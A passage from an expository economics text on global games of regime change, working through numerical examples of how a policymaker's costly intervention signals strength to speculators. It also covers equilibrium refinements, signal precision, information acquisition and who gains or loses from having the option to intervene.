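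In the inactive-policy equilibrium, an unexpected rise to 0.7 would cost the policymaker 0.2. A policymaker with θ below 0.2 would lose by taking this measure even if nobody attacked. One with θ above 0.56 would also lose, because fewer than 20% of agents would attack if she did nothing. The criterion therefore requires agents to believe that θ is between 0.2 and 0.56, unless their private signals rule that out.

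Unlike the buyer who learns that a car is good, these agents don't know what to do next. The permitted range includes regimes on both sides of 0.5, so agents with signals below 0.5 may believe that the regime will fall, and those with higher signals may believe that it will survive. The same agents then attack as before the rise. Angeletos and colleagues prove that the inactive-policy equilibrium and every active-policy equilibrium of the kind in the table above pass the test in this way.

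The proof uses agents who keep the same cutoff after a surprise, so it doesn't cover the versions in which agents attack more. But the criterion doesn't rule out those versions in the running example. Every regime between 0.2 and 0.56 would fall if everyone attacked, so an agent who expects everyone to attack is right to attack too.

The criterion allows the beliefs that the inactive-policy equilibrium needs, but they are not necessarily the most natural ones. Suppose an agent with a signal of 0.5 sees the cost of attacking rise to 0.7 and treats all the permitted values of θ as equally likely. Her signal puts θ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the criterion narrows this to between 0.4 and 0.56. She then thinks the chance of a collapse is 0.1/0.16, or 62.5%, which is too low to justify an attack that costs 0.7. So the equilibrium holds only if agents put somewhat more weight on the weaker regimes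 in that range. If the policymaker burned 0.2 instead, attacking would still cost 0.5, and a 62.5% chance of collapse would be more than enough to justify it.

Kreps and Sobel also report the criticism that the criterion compares each surprise move with what the sender would have got in equilibrium, as if the equilibrium were a secure status quo. If there is reason to doubt the equilibrium, there is also reason to doubt its payoffs.

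One way around this problem is to ensure that no observation is ever off the equilibrium path. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) list noisy observation of signals among the approaches that avoid such criticisms. In the version of Angeletos and colleagues' model where errors in reading r can be arbitrarily large, no reading proves that somebody has made an unexpected move, so Bayes' rule always applies.

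Both kinds of equilibrium still exist when agents read r with error. If agents expect no interventions, they treat a high reading as an error and act only on their private signals about θ, so intervening is pointless. If they expect policymakers of intermediate strength to intervene, a high reading is evidence that θ is intermediate and that other agents have seen high readings too. Each agent then has reason to attack less, which makes intervening worthwhile. As the errors shrink, agents' strategies approach those in the game where everyone sees r exactly. Which equilibrium arises therefore doesn't depend on what agents believe about moves that never happen.

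### Taking the game apart

If the policymaker had to set r before learning θ, her choice would reveal nothing about θ, just like a law that raises the cost of attacking every regime equally. The game would then have only one equilibrium.

Having many small agents is also essential. A single trader with the resources of the whole crowd doesn't need to guess what others will do, and with precise signals she would topple nearly every regime with θ below 1. In their 2003 paper, Angeletos and colleagues note that different off-path beliefs might still support several equilibria in this case, but that tests like the intuitive criterion would typically leave only one. With many small agents, whether a regime with θ between 0 and 0.5 survives remains undetermined, however precise the signals are.

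Fixing the policy in advance, however, means that agents can't learn from it and that it can't depend on how strong the regime is. Lukyanov and Yosifov separate these two effects with their hidden investor, who reveals nothing but still buys only when the peg seems to be of intermediate strength. In their example, this dependence on strength is enough to replace the single equilibrium with three.

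The proof looks at the trader whose signal is at the cutoff that all the traders use. More aggressive trading raises the collapse threshold, the level of strength below which the peg falls. Without the investor, this trader's chance of success declines steadily as the threshold rises, so it equals the cost of attacking at only one threshold. In the paper's example, the cost is 0.919 and that threshold is 0.081.

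The investor's purchases lower the trader's chance of success only at some thresholds. The effect vanishes as the threshold (measured as if the investor didn't buy) approaches zero, and the investor doesn't buy at all between 0.049 and 0.09. At a threshold of 0.02, the purchases reduce the chance from about 0.98 to 0.90. As the threshold rises, the chance therefore falls below the cost of 0.919 at about 0.004, rises above it at about 0.044 and falls below it again at about 0.081. These three crossings are the equilibria.

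The number of equilibria also depends on what the purchases cost the investor. If saving the peg is worth 1 to the investor and buying costs more than 0.926, the investor never buys and the equilibrium is unique. The two extra equilibria can arise beside the ordinary one only if the cost is between 0.676 and 0.926, because buying must be worthwhile when traders are cautious but not in the ordinary equilibrium. A cost in this range doesn't guarantee multiple equilibria. The example uses 0.71, and Lukyanov and Yosifov prove that there are at least three equilibria for every cost between 0.70 and 0.72 with the other numbers unchanged.

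The theorem doesn't show which of the three equilibria traders would play, so even if a policymaker hides a limited defence to avoid sending a signal, the outcome may still depend on what traders expect.

### What every equilibrium has in common

If expectations decide so much, the model might seem compatible with any evidence. Angeletos and Pavan show that it isn't, by looking for predictions that hold whichever equilibrium agents play. Suppose an economist has data on many past crises but doesn't know what agents expected in each. She gives equal chances to the inactive-policy equilibrium and to the active-policy equilibria in which agents stop at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With σ = 0.1, she would predict:

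| Strength θ | Chance that the regime falls | Chance that the policymaker intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.35 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0% | 0% |

Assigning different odds to the five equilibria would change the numbers, but some features would remain. Angeletos and Pavan prove that a weaker regime is always at least as likely to fall as a stronger one, and that only policymakers of intermediate strength ever intervene. They also prove that if agents demand a higher r1, more regimes fall and the range of policymakers who intervene gets no wider. In the running example, its width shrinks from 0.16 when agents stop at 0.6 to 0.04 when they stop at 0.9. The range also depends on how precise the agents' signals are.

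These predictions are about probabilities, which suits real data. In a model with one equilibrium, equally strong regimes always have the same outcome, so a researcher has to attribute exceptions to measurement error or missing variables. Here, two equally strong regimes can have different outcomes because agents expected different things in each case.

None of the predictions would hold if θ were common knowledge. Angeletos and Pavan show that a regime with θ = 0.9 could then fall while one with θ = 0.1 survived, and a policymaker could end up taking any measure that cost no more than her regime was worth. Private signals therefore rule out many outcomes in this game, even though they don't select a single equilibrium.

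The prediction about who intervenes relies on some assumptions. If agents' errors can be arbitrarily large, there are also equilibria in which every policymaker above θL intervenes. Agents in these equilibria would attack any regime that did not raise the cost of attacking, no matter how good their private signals were. Angeletos and Pavan find this implausible and exclude it by assuming that intervention is never worthwhile for a strong enough policymaker. They also point out that these equilibria no longer exist if there is any chance that very strong policymakers are unable to intervene and agents can't observe this.

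They also assume that a stronger regime is worth more to its policymaker. Angeletos and colleagues consider a policymaker who values the regime equally whatever its strength. If it were always worth 0.5 to her and the measure cost 0.2, she would intervene even at θ = 0.01. The policymakers who intervene would then be those with the weakest regimes that could survive. The same can happen if the countries with the weakest economies would suffer most from a devaluation. In either case, agents who saw an intervention could infer that the regime was among the weakest that can be saved.

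## How signal precision changes when policymakers intervene

In the active-policy equilibria described so far, agents estimated θ with errors of up to 0.1, saw the policy exactly and had no public news about the regime. Changing each assumption has a different effect on how often policymakers intervene and how often regimes fall.

### More precise private signals

The weakest policymaker who intervenes has a regime worth exactly what the measure costs, however much agents know, so θL = C(r1) contains no σ. The upper limit, θH, does contain σ and falls towards θL as signals become more precise. With r1 = 0.7 it is 0.2 + 1.2σ:

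| Noise σ | Regime falls if θ is below | Policymakers who intervene | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.212 | 0.012 |

At any level of noise, a policymaker with θ = 0.2 would face an attack by 80% of agents if she did nothing. Policymakers stop intervening once the attack they would otherwise face falls to 20%, which equals the cost of the measure. When σ is 1, the attack shrinks so slowly as θ rises that even policymakers with θ between 1 and 1.4 intervene, although their regimes would survive an attack by everyone. When σ is 0.01, the attack shrinks from 80% to 20% while θ rises by only 0.012, so policymakers stop intervening at θ = 0.212.

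Angeletos and Pavan derive a prediction from this that doesn't depend on knowing which equilibrium agents play. The economist in the earlier example gives equal chances to the inactive-policy equilibrium and to those in which agents stop attacking at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. She expects 60% of regimes with θ between 0 and 0.5 to fall, whether σ is 0.1 or 0.01. But she expects 16% of their policymakers to intervene when σ is 0.1 and only 1.6% when it is 0.01.

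Her forecast assumes that agents don't become more or less aggressive as their information improves. The model allows such a link but doesn't require it, and if agents with precise signals demanded a higher r1, more regimes would fall. Angeletos and Pavan therefore also calculate the highest and lowest probabilities that any mix of equilibria can produce. As σ shrinks, the highest possible probability of an intervention goes to zero, but the probability of a collapse can still be anything from 0 to 100% for θ between 0 and 0.5.

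When signals are very precise, an observer could learn little about what agents expect from a record of policy decisions. If σ is 0.01, a policymaker with θ = 0.35 does nothing in both the equilibrium where agents stop at 0.7 and the inactive-policy equilibrium, but her regime survives only in the first.

### Why well-informed agents make the measure unnecessary

If a policymaker with θ = 0.3 does nothing when σ is 0.1, 30% of agents will have signals below the cutoff of 0.26 and attack. That is just enough to put her regime on the edge of collapse, so she intervenes. One of these agents might have a signal of 0.22, which means θ could be as low as 0.12. But a policymaker that weak would not have intervened to save the regime.

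When σ is 0.01, every agent's signal is between 0.29 and 0.31, so every agent knows that θ is at least 0.28. Any policymaker with θ above 0.2 could save her regime by intervening, so agents know that an attack would fail. They don't attack, and this policymaker does not need to intervene. Agents would have learned from an intervention that θ is at least 0.2, but they already know this from their own signals.

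The policymaker must still be able to raise the cost of attacking. If a law prevented this, the threshold would be 0.5 however precise the signals were, and a regime with θ = 0.3 would fall. Agents must also expect a higher cost to work. In the inactive-policy equilibrium they don't, so precise signals don't help her.

### What happens when the noise is exactly zero

It would be natural to expect the game with tiny noise to resemble the game with none. Angeletos and Pavan show that it doesn't. Take a policymaker with θ = 0.4 and ask how high she might raise the cost of attacking in some equilibrium or other, if she raises it at all:

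| Noise σ | Levels she might choose |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.833 to 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.896 to 0.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.8996 to 0.9 |
| 0 | Anything above 0.5, up to 0.9 |

As σ shrinks, the possible intervention levels narrow to 0.9, where the policymaker's cost of intervening equals the value of the regime. At σ = 0, they expand again to every level whose cost is no greater than that value.

When everyone knows θ exactly, agents can treat each strength as a separate game. They might stop attacking a regime with θ = 0.4 only when the cost of attacking reaches 0.8, but stop attacking one with θ = 0.41 when it reaches 0.6. They could also attack a regime with θ = 0.42 whatever its policymaker did. She couldn't save it by copying the policy of a weaker regime, because agents would know its true strength.

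With any noise, some agents can't distinguish two regime strengths that are close enough (less than 2σ apart in the running example), so they can't respond differently to each. What they do at one strength therefore limits what they can do at the next, and so on up to regimes so strong that no policymaker would intervene to defend them. A smaller σ adds steps to this sequence, but the sequence still reaches those regimes.

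People may not follow such a long chain of reasoning. *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack* (Szkup and Trevino, 2015) reports an experiment in which subjects could pay for more precise private signals before deciding whether to attack. Subjects broadly followed the strategies that the theory suggests, but as their signals became more precise, their choices moved towards the efficient outcome, which pays the players most, and away from the risk-dominant one that global games predict. In the running example without interventions, the agents would earn most by jointly attacking every regime below 1, whereas the theory predicts that they attack only those below 0.5. So the calculations for σ = 0.01 are probably a worse guide to behaviour than those for σ = 0.1.

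How much noise there is in real crises is an empirical question. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) fits a regime-change game to coups d'état, once assuming that information is almost perfectly precise and once estimating how informative it is. The method relies on the game having a single equilibrium, which may not be the case when a government can act first and reveal information by doing so.

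### When agents see the policy imperfectly

Agents may also be unsure what the policymaker has done. For example, one trader may read about an interest rate rise in the news, while another infers it from what her broker charges. Angeletos and colleagues study two versions of the game in which each agent receives only a private signal of the policy, r.

In one version, readings are never off by more than a small amount, η (eta). Suppose η is 0.01. If the policymaker leaves the cost at 0.5, all readings are between 0.49 and 0.51, and if she raises it to 0.7, they are between 0.69 and 0.71. No reading fits both cases, so each agent can tell what happened and knows that everyone else can too. Agents become commonly certain of the intervention without any public announcement. This depends on policymakers using only two levels that are far apart. If the level rose smoothly with θ, an agent could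 never be sure what the others had concluded from their readings.

The policymaker is now tempted to do slightly less than agents expect and hope that few of them notice. Suppose a policymaker with θ = 0.32 chooses 0.695 instead of 0.7, which saves her 0.005. If errors are uniform, a quarter of agents get readings below 0.69 and realise that she chose less than 0.7. These agents go back to attacking if their signals of θ are below 0.26, which is true of a fifth of them. The resulting attack by 5% of agents costs her ten times what she saved.

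The smaller η is, the more agents notice a given cut in the intervention. In the example, the policymaker doesn't benefit from a cut as long as η is below 0.1. Small interventions are harder to sustain, because an equilibrium in which agents stop attacking at 0.51 requires η below 0.005. When the errors are small enough, θL and θH are the same as when agents see the policy exactly.

In the other version, agents can't rule out any policy from their readings. With a small probability, an agent's reading is unrelated to the actual policy, r, and equals the baseline of 0.5 plus an error. Otherwise it equals r plus an error. The errors are always positive and can be of any size, though large ones are rare.

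A noisy reading of the policy can still help an agent judge whether the policymaker intervened. Suppose that 5% of readings are unrelated to the policy and that the average error is 0.05. A reading of 0.7 or more is then about 52 times as likely if the policymaker raised the cost to 0.7 as if she did nothing. A reading below 0.7 is 20 times as likely if she did nothing. Because Angeletos and colleagues assume exponentially distributed errors, these ratios are the same for all readings on the same side of 0.7, so agents only need to know which side theirs is on. They use a lower cutoff for their signals about θ after a high reading than after a low one.

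The agent must combine these odds with how likely she already thought an intervention was. In the inactive-policy equilibrium that likelihood is zero, and multiplying it by 52 still gives zero, so she ignores the reading. In an active-policy equilibrium, the same reading is strong evidence of an intervention. Cutting the average error to 0.01 would raise the odds from 52 to several hundred million, but both equilibria would remain.

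Private signals about θ lead to a single equilibrium in the no-signalling benchmark, but private readings of r don't do so here, because how much they reveal about θ depends on which policymakers intervene, and that depends on how agents respond to their readings. For a signal about θ, the value of σ fixes how much it reveals.

### When better information makes a crisis more likely

In the running example, σ affects who intervenes but not the benchmark threshold, which stays at 0.5 because a successful attack always earns 0.5 and a failed one always loses 0.5. *Information quality and crises in regime-change games* (Iachan and Nenov, 2015) examines what happens when these payoffs vary with the strength of the regime. Its model has no policymaker who moves first, so it corresponds to the no-signalling benchmark.

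In a currency attack, a successful speculator earns more when the economy is weaker, because the currency drops further once the peg breaks. A speculator who fails loses only the cost of the trade, however strong the economy is. In a bank run, payoffs instead vary with the bank's strength when the run fails, because depositors who withdrew early miss out on a return that is higher the stronger the bank is.

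The running example can be changed to fit each case. For the currency attack, let a successful attack earn 1 − θ instead of 0.5. For the bank run, let a failed attack lose θ instead of 0.5. The regime then falls if θ is below:

| Noise σ | Currency attack | Fixed payoffs | Bank run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.516 | 0.5 | 0.484 |
| 0.4 | 0.555 | 0.5 | 0.445 |

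Less precise signals make agents give more weight to extreme values of θ. A speculator who attacks gains more if the economy is extremely weak but loses no more if it is extremely strong, so less precise signals encourage her to attack. A depositor who runs loses more if the bank is extremely strong, so less precise signals encourage her to wait. More precise signals therefore make currency crises rarer and bank runs more common. Iachan and Nenov also consider lenders deciding whether to renew a loan. Both of their payoffs vary with θ, and the more sensitive one tends to determine whether more precise signals make a crisis more or less likely.

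These effects apply to the inactive-policy equilibrium, whose threshold is the same as in the benchmark. In the currency case, a peg with θ = 0.53 would fall in that equilibrium if σ were 0.4 and survive if σ were 0.1. In an active-policy equilibrium, the collapse threshold θL still depends only on the policymaker's own costs and benefits, so precision affects which policymakers intervene but not the threshold.

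An experiment casts doubt on the prediction for currency attacks. Helland, Iachan and colleagues (2021), in *Information quality and regime change*, gave subjects payoffs for which less precise signals should have led to more attacks. The subjects became more cautious instead, and regimes became more stable.

Public information works differently, because agents use it to predict each other as well as the regime. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism persists, makes this point about revolts, arguing that people who hold the same grievance separately are not a movement and that a precise public signal restores their power to coordinate. To isolate this effect, Iachan and Nenov keep the overall precision of agents' information fixed and change how much of it is public. A larger public share raises the collapse threshold when the public news is bad and lowers it when the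 news is good. They prove this for private signals that are much more precise than the public news.

An intervention is also public news, but what agents learn from it depends on which policymakers they expect to intervene. For example, a rise in the cost of attacking shows that θ is at least 0.2 only if agents expect weaker policymakers not to raise it. By contrast, a published figure for a central bank's reserves means the same thing whatever traders expect of the bank.

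### Agents who choose how much to learn

Traders can also partly choose σ by paying for research. In Szkup and Trevino's *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change*, agents choose the precision of their signals before deciding whether to attack. Although an agent has more reason to attack when others do, she doesn't always have more reason to buy information when others buy it. The amount agents buy can also be inefficient.

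In Liao and Szkup (2026), each agent gets one free private signal and can then pay for another. Agents whose first signals are near the cutoff buy a second, because they are the most likely to change their minds. The option to buy a second signal doesn't change the collapse threshold, whatever the signal's cost or precision. When a regime is exactly at the threshold, the extra information leads as many agents to switch to attacking as to switch to staying out, so the size of the attack doesn't change.

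Away from the threshold, cheaper information does change the size of attacks, making them smaller for regimes that will survive and larger for regimes that will fall. The model has no policymaker who could intervene, but in the active-policy equilibrium, the prospect of attacks on regimes that could survive leads some policymakers to intervene. Cheaper information should therefore make interventions rarer, just as a smaller σ does.

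The result requires agents to have no public information about θ, and holds approximately if they have little. When public information suggests that the regime is strong, the chance to buy a second signal makes a collapse more likely, because more agents switch to attacking than away from it. When it suggests that the regime is weak, a collapse becomes less likely.

Who gets the additional information matters too. Liao and Szkup consider a planner who wants agents to act together and gives a second signal only to those who would otherwise hold back. A defender would instead want to inform only the agents who are about to attack. If both signals were equally precise, with normally distributed errors, an eighth of all agents would then decide not to attack a regime at the threshold, and in the running example the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. But the defender would have to know each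 agent's private signal to do this. Liao and Szkup prove that subsidizing agents' research, by contrast, leaves the threshold unchanged, even if the amount depends on whether the agent goes on to attack.

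## Which policymakers gain and which lose

A policymaker whose regime would have fallen without an intervention can only gain from having the option to intervene. One whose regime would have survived anyway may lose from having that option, because agents draw conclusions about her when she does nothing. Whether she loses depends mainly on how noisy the agents' signals are.

### An example with noisy signals

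Suppose σ is 1 in the running example, so an agent's signal can be off by up to 1 in either direction. In the no-signalling benchmark, agents attack if their signals are below 0.5, whatever the level of noise, and the attack on a regime of strength θ has size (1.5 − θ)/2. A regime with θ = 1.2 could withstand an attack by everyone, but 15% of agents still attack it because their signals are below 0.5.

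When policymakers can intervene, the outcome depends on the level at which agents stop attacking. If they stop at 0.7, policymakers with θ between 0.2 and 1.4 intervene, and agents who see no intervention attack if their signals are below 0.8. If they stop at 0.9, only policymakers between 0.4 and 0.8 intervene, and the cutoff after no intervention is 0.6. The policymaker's payoffs are:

| Strength θ | No-signalling benchmark | Agents stop at 0.7 | Agents stop at 0.9 |
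|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 (falls) | 0.10 (pays) | 0 (falls) |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.40 (pays) | 0.20 (pays) |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.70 (pays) | 0.55 |
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.00 (pays) | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The policymaker with θ = 0.3 loses her regime in the benchmark. She can save it at a cost of 0.2 if agents stop attacking once the measure reaches 0.7. If they stop only at 0.9, the measure costs more than the regime is worth, and she loses the regime as in the benchmark.

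The policymaker with θ = 1.5 does nothing in all three cases, and in the benchmark nobody attacks her. When agents expect policymakers to intervene at 0.7, 15% of agents attack her because she hasn't intervened. When they expect intervention at 0.9, 5% do.

If agents stop at 0.7, the policymaker with θ = 1.2 intervenes at a cost of 0.2, because 30% of them would attack if she did nothing. In the benchmark, only 15% would attack, and she would rather withstand that than intervene at that cost. The attack she avoids is twice as large because agents expect policymakers like her to intervene.

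### How inaction comes to look like weakness

Suppose an agent has a signal of 0.7 and thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.3 to 1.7. In the benchmark, regimes with θ below 0.5 fall, so she puts the chance of a collapse at 0.8/2, or 40%, and doesn't attack. Now suppose she expects policymakers with θ between 0.2 and 1.4 to intervene, and she sees no intervention. She concludes that θ is either between −0.3 and 0.2, where the regime falls, or between 1.4 and 1.7, where it survives. She puts the chance of a collapse at 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and attacks.

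The option to intervene changes her estimate in two ways. Regimes between 0.2 and 0.5 no longer fall, because their policymakers intervene, and this makes an attack less attractive. But when she sees no intervention, she also rules out every regime between 0.5 and 1.4, all of which would have survived in the benchmark, and this makes an attack more attractive. At this level of noise, the second effect is larger.

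With more precise signals, fewer strong policymakers intervene, so an agent who sees no intervention can rule out fewer strong regimes. When σ is 0.25 and agents stop attacking at a signal of 0.7, the policymakers who intervene have θ between 0.2 and 0.5, and all of them would have lost their regimes in the benchmark. An agent with a signal of 0.4 would see a 70% chance of collapse in the benchmark. If she expects these policymakers to intervene and sees no intervention, she concludes that θ is either between 0.15 and 0.2 or between 0.5 and 0.65. The chance of collapse is then 25%, so she does not attack.

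### What changes when agents demand a higher level

Lukyanov asks how the policymaker's payoff differs between active-policy equilibria with different levels of r1. He finds that the answer changes at a critical noise level of

σ = (1 − r0)/(2r0),

which is 0.5 in the running example. Above it, a higher r1 hurts the policymakers who intervene and helps those who do nothing and face an attack. At or below it, a higher r1 helps nobody.

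The effect on policymakers who intervene is the same at any level of noise. They face no attack and bear the cost C(r1), so their payoff is θ − C(r1), which falls by the full amount of any increase in the cost. If r1 rises far enough, the weakest of them give up their regimes.

A policymaker who does nothing and survives gets

θ − (xN + σ − θ)/2σ,

which is her regime's value minus the attack. Here r1 matters only through the cutoff after no intervention, which is

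xN = σ + θL(1 − 2σr0/(1 − r0)).

A higher r1 always raises θL, because θL = C(r1). The effect on the cutoff xN depends on the sign of the bracket. When σ is below the critical level, the bracket is positive, so xN rises with r1 and more agents attack. Above that level the bracket is negative, so a higher r1 lowers xN and fewer agents attack.

In the running example, the formula reduces to xN = σ + θL(1 − 2σ). At σ = 1, the cutoff is 1 − θL, so raising r1 from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6 and reduces the attack on a policymaker who does nothing by 10 percentage points. At σ = 0.25, the cutoff is 0.25 + θL/2, so the same change in r1 raises it from 0.35 to 0.45 and increases the attack by 20 percentage points.

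The effect changes sign because a higher r1 adds policymakers to both ends of the inactive group. When r1 rises from 0.7 to 0.9, policymakers between 0.2 and 0.4 stop intervening and lose their regimes, which makes inaction a worse signal. At σ = 1, those between 0.8 and 1.4 also stop intervening, but they survive, which makes inaction a better signal. This second group is larger, so agents become less inclined to attack. At σ = 0.25, the upper limit of the intervention range stays at 0.5, so only the weak policymakers join the inactive group.

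The payoffs at σ = 0.25 show how everyone does worse when agents demand more:

| Strength θ | No-signalling benchmark | Agents stop at 0.7 | Agents stop at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 (falls) | 0.10 (pays) | 0 (falls) |
| 0.45 | 0 (falls) | 0.25 (pays) | 0.05 (pays) |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Lukyanov says that when signals are precise, a higher r1 lowers the policymaker's payoff at every strength. This is a slight overstatement, because the higher r1 makes no difference if the regime falls either way or if nobody attacks it either way.

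His result for noisy signals applies to small changes in r1, and a large change can move a policymaker from one group to the other. At σ = 1, the policymaker with θ = 1.2 gets almost 1.2 if agents stop attacking at the slightest rise in the cost. As r1 rises, she has to take a stronger measure, and her payoff falls to 0.93 at an r1 of about 0.77. Above that level she does nothing, and her payoff climbs back to 1.05 as the attack on her shrinks. She does equally well at r1 = 0.7 and r1 = 0.9. Policymakers with θ above 1.2 whom agents might attack do better at 0.9, and those with θ below 1.2 who can save their regimes do better at 0.7.

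Lukyanov calls a higher r1 a more aggressive intervention, but r1 is the level that agents expect, and no single policymaker can change it. The result is therefore not a reason for strong policymakers to intervene more forcefully. If agents stop attacking at 0.7 and the policymaker with θ = 1.5 raises the cost of attacking to 0.9, the intervention costs her 0.4 and leaves her with 1.1. She gets 1.45 only if agents expected 0.9 from the start and she does not intervene.

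The comparison also leaves out the agents, who often gain when the policymaker loses. At σ = 0.25, a regime with θ = 0.3 survives if agents stop attacking at 0.7, and nobody earns anything from attacking it. If they stop at 0.9, 80% of them attack it and earn 0.5 each. So it is generally impossible to rank the equilibria in a way that suits everyone, even when signals are precise enough for all policymakers to prefer a low r1.

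### Comparing the outcome with no option to intervene

Angeletos and Pavan instead ask whether a policymaker is better off with the option to intervene than with the cost of attacking fixed at r0. They prove that, for any given r1, either no policymaker is worse off with the option and some are better off, or only policymakers stronger than some θ†, which is at or above the benchmark threshold, can be worse off.

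A policymaker whose regime falls in the benchmark gets nothing, so the option to intervene can't make her worse off. If her regime is worth more than the measure costs, she gains from having the option, whether or not she uses it.

A policymaker whose regime survives in the benchmark can also limit her loss to C(r1), because she can always choose r1 and face no attack. She gains if the benchmark attack would have cost her more than C(r1). If it would have cost her less, she may lose, but only if inaction now brings a larger attack than it did in the benchmark, which requires xN to be above x0.

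In the example with σ = 1, the benchmark attack is 20% at θ = 1.1, which equals the cost of raising r to 0.7. So when agents stop attacking at r = 0.7, policymakers with θ between 0.2 and 1.1 gain and those between 1.1 and 1.8 lose. When agents stop at r = 0.9, policymakers between 0.4 and 0.7 gain and those between 0.7 and 1.6 lose. The second group of losers is larger, but each loses at most 0.05, compared with up to 0.15 when agents stop at r = 0.7.

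The losses are small compared with the gains. At σ = 1, no policymaker loses more than about 0.17 relative to the benchmark payoff, whatever level agents expect. A policymaker with θ just below 0.5 gains almost 0.5 if agents give way at the first sign of a defence.

Angeletos and Pavan also calculate the best and worst equilibrium payoffs for a policymaker of a given strength. The best is nearly the full value of her regime, because in some equilibrium a tiny rise in the cost of attacking, which barely reduces her payoff, stops the attack. The worst can be below the benchmark payoff, but only for strong policymakers. As the noise in agents' information shrinks towards zero, the worst payoff approaches the benchmark for every strength, so a policymaker facing well-informed agents has practically nothing to lose from having the option to intervene.

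As signals become more precise (σ goes to zero), the cutoff after no intervention approaches θL, while the benchmark cutoff approaches the higher value θ0. A policymaker who does not intervene then faces a smaller attack than in the benchmark.

### Why the two results seem to conflict

According to the abstract of Lukyanov's paper, when private information is imprecise, signalling benefits a policymaker if the regime is strong and harms her if it is weak. Compared with the benchmark, however, signalling benefits her if the regime is weak and harms her if it is strong. At σ = 1, it saves a regime of strength 0.3 and lowers the policymaker's payoff at strength 1.5.

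Both findings are correct, but Lukyanov's is about raising r1 when policymakers can already signal. A higher r1 moves the outcome back towards the benchmark, so it takes away some of what the weak gained and gives back some of what the strong lost. The formula for the cutoff makes this visible. It can be rewritten as a weighted average:

xN = (1 − w)σ + w·x0, where w = θL/θ0.

When the measure costs almost nothing, w is close to 0 and the cutoff is close to σ. When the measure costs as much as θ0, w is 1 and the cutoff equals the benchmark cutoff, x0. The range of policymakers who intervene is then the single point θ0, and Angeletos and Pavan note that every policymaker gets her benchmark payoff.

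The cutoff starts at σ because every policymaker with θ from 0 to 2σ uses a measure that is nearly free. An agent who sees no intervention therefore knows that θ is outside this range. If her signal is below σ, she also knows that θ is less than 2σ, so she concludes that it is negative and attacks. If her signal is above σ, she knows that θ is positive, so she concludes that it is more than 2σ and stays out.

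Whether a higher r1 helps strong policymakers therefore depends on whether σ is above or below x0. At σ = 1, the cutoff falls from 1 to 0.5 as r1 rises but stays above the benchmark cutoff. Strong policymakers therefore lose from the option to intervene, but they lose less when r1 is higher. At σ = 0.25, the cutoff rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as r1 rises, so they gain from the option, but they gain less when r1 is higher.

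Setting σ equal to x0 = 1 − r0 + σ(1 − 2r0) gives σ = (1 − r0)/(2r0), Lukyanov's critical noise level. With uniform errors, this is therefore the noise level above which a higher r1 helps strong policymakers, and also the level above which having the option at all can hurt them.

### Whether the option is worth having

If a policymaker could give up the option to intervene before learning how strong her regime is, Angeletos and Pavan observe that keeping it would either benefit her at every strength or work like insurance. As insurance, it would leave her worse off if her regime turned out to be strong and better off if it turned out to be weak.

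Their result doesn't settle whether the insurance is good value. In the example with σ = 1, the option makes no difference outside the range from 0 to 2. If the policymaker gives equal weight to every strength in that range, her average payoff is:

| | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| No option to intervene | 0.8125 |
| Agents stop at 0.7 | 0.8500 |
| Agents stop at 0.8 | 0.8125 |
| Agents stop at 0.9 | 0.8000 |

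The option to intervene raises policymakers' average payoff if the level r1 at which agents stop attacking is below 0.8. Above 0.8 it lowers the average, and the loss is largest at 0.9. At that level the option saves only regimes with strength between 0.4 and 0.5, whose survival is worth little more to their policymakers than the cost of the measure, while strong policymakers still face larger attacks than in the benchmark. As r1 rises from 0.9 towards 1, the strong policymakers' losses vanish and the average payoff returns to 0.8125.

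A policymaker who expected agents to hold out for 0.9 would therefore prefer, on average, not to have the option, which is one reason she might want to stay uninformed about θ. She might still want to keep the option if losing the regime would be a disaster for her, just as people buy fire insurance at a premium above their expected losses. In the running example, when σ is 0.5 or below, the option doesn't make her worse off at any strength, so she has no reason to give it up.

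### How the critical noise level depends on the assumptions

A noise level of 0.5 is high. An agent with σ = 0.5 can only narrow θ down to a range of length 1, which is as long as the whole range in which the agents' behaviour decides the outcome. But the critical level depends on the baseline cost of attacking:

| Baseline cost r0 | Critical noise level |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
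| 0.8 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.056 |

For a currency trader, the baseline cost is usually very low. Suppose she borrows a currency for a week at an annual interest rate of 10% and expects a devaluation of 15% if the peg breaks. The loan costs her about 0.2%, so r0 is about 0.013 and the critical noise level is about 38. No market is that badly informed, so strong central banks are probably at little risk of harm when traders notice that interest rates haven't gone up. People considering a revolt may face a cost that is large compared with what they would gain from success. The critical noise level could then be low enough for a strong government to lose from having the option to crack down.

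That argument requires that the government minds an attack it survives. In the model, an attack by 15% of agents lowers the policymaker's payoff by 0.15 even if the regime is safe, as it might for a central bank that has to spend reserves. Angeletos and Pavan's framework also covers a policymaker who cares only about whether the regime survives, such as a candidate who only wants to win an election. At σ = 1 and r1 = 0.7, such a policymaker would intervene only if θ were between 0.2 and 0.44, because a stronger regime would survive without intervening. The cutoff after no intervention would be 0.32, below the benchmark cutoff of 0.5.

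If failed attacks did policymakers no harm, the option to intervene would hurt nobody, however noisy the signals were, because the policymakers who intervene would all have lost their regimes in the benchmark. Raising r1 to 0.9 would help nobody either. So both the harm to strong policymakers and the benefit they get from a higher r1 come from the cost of attacks that were going to fail.

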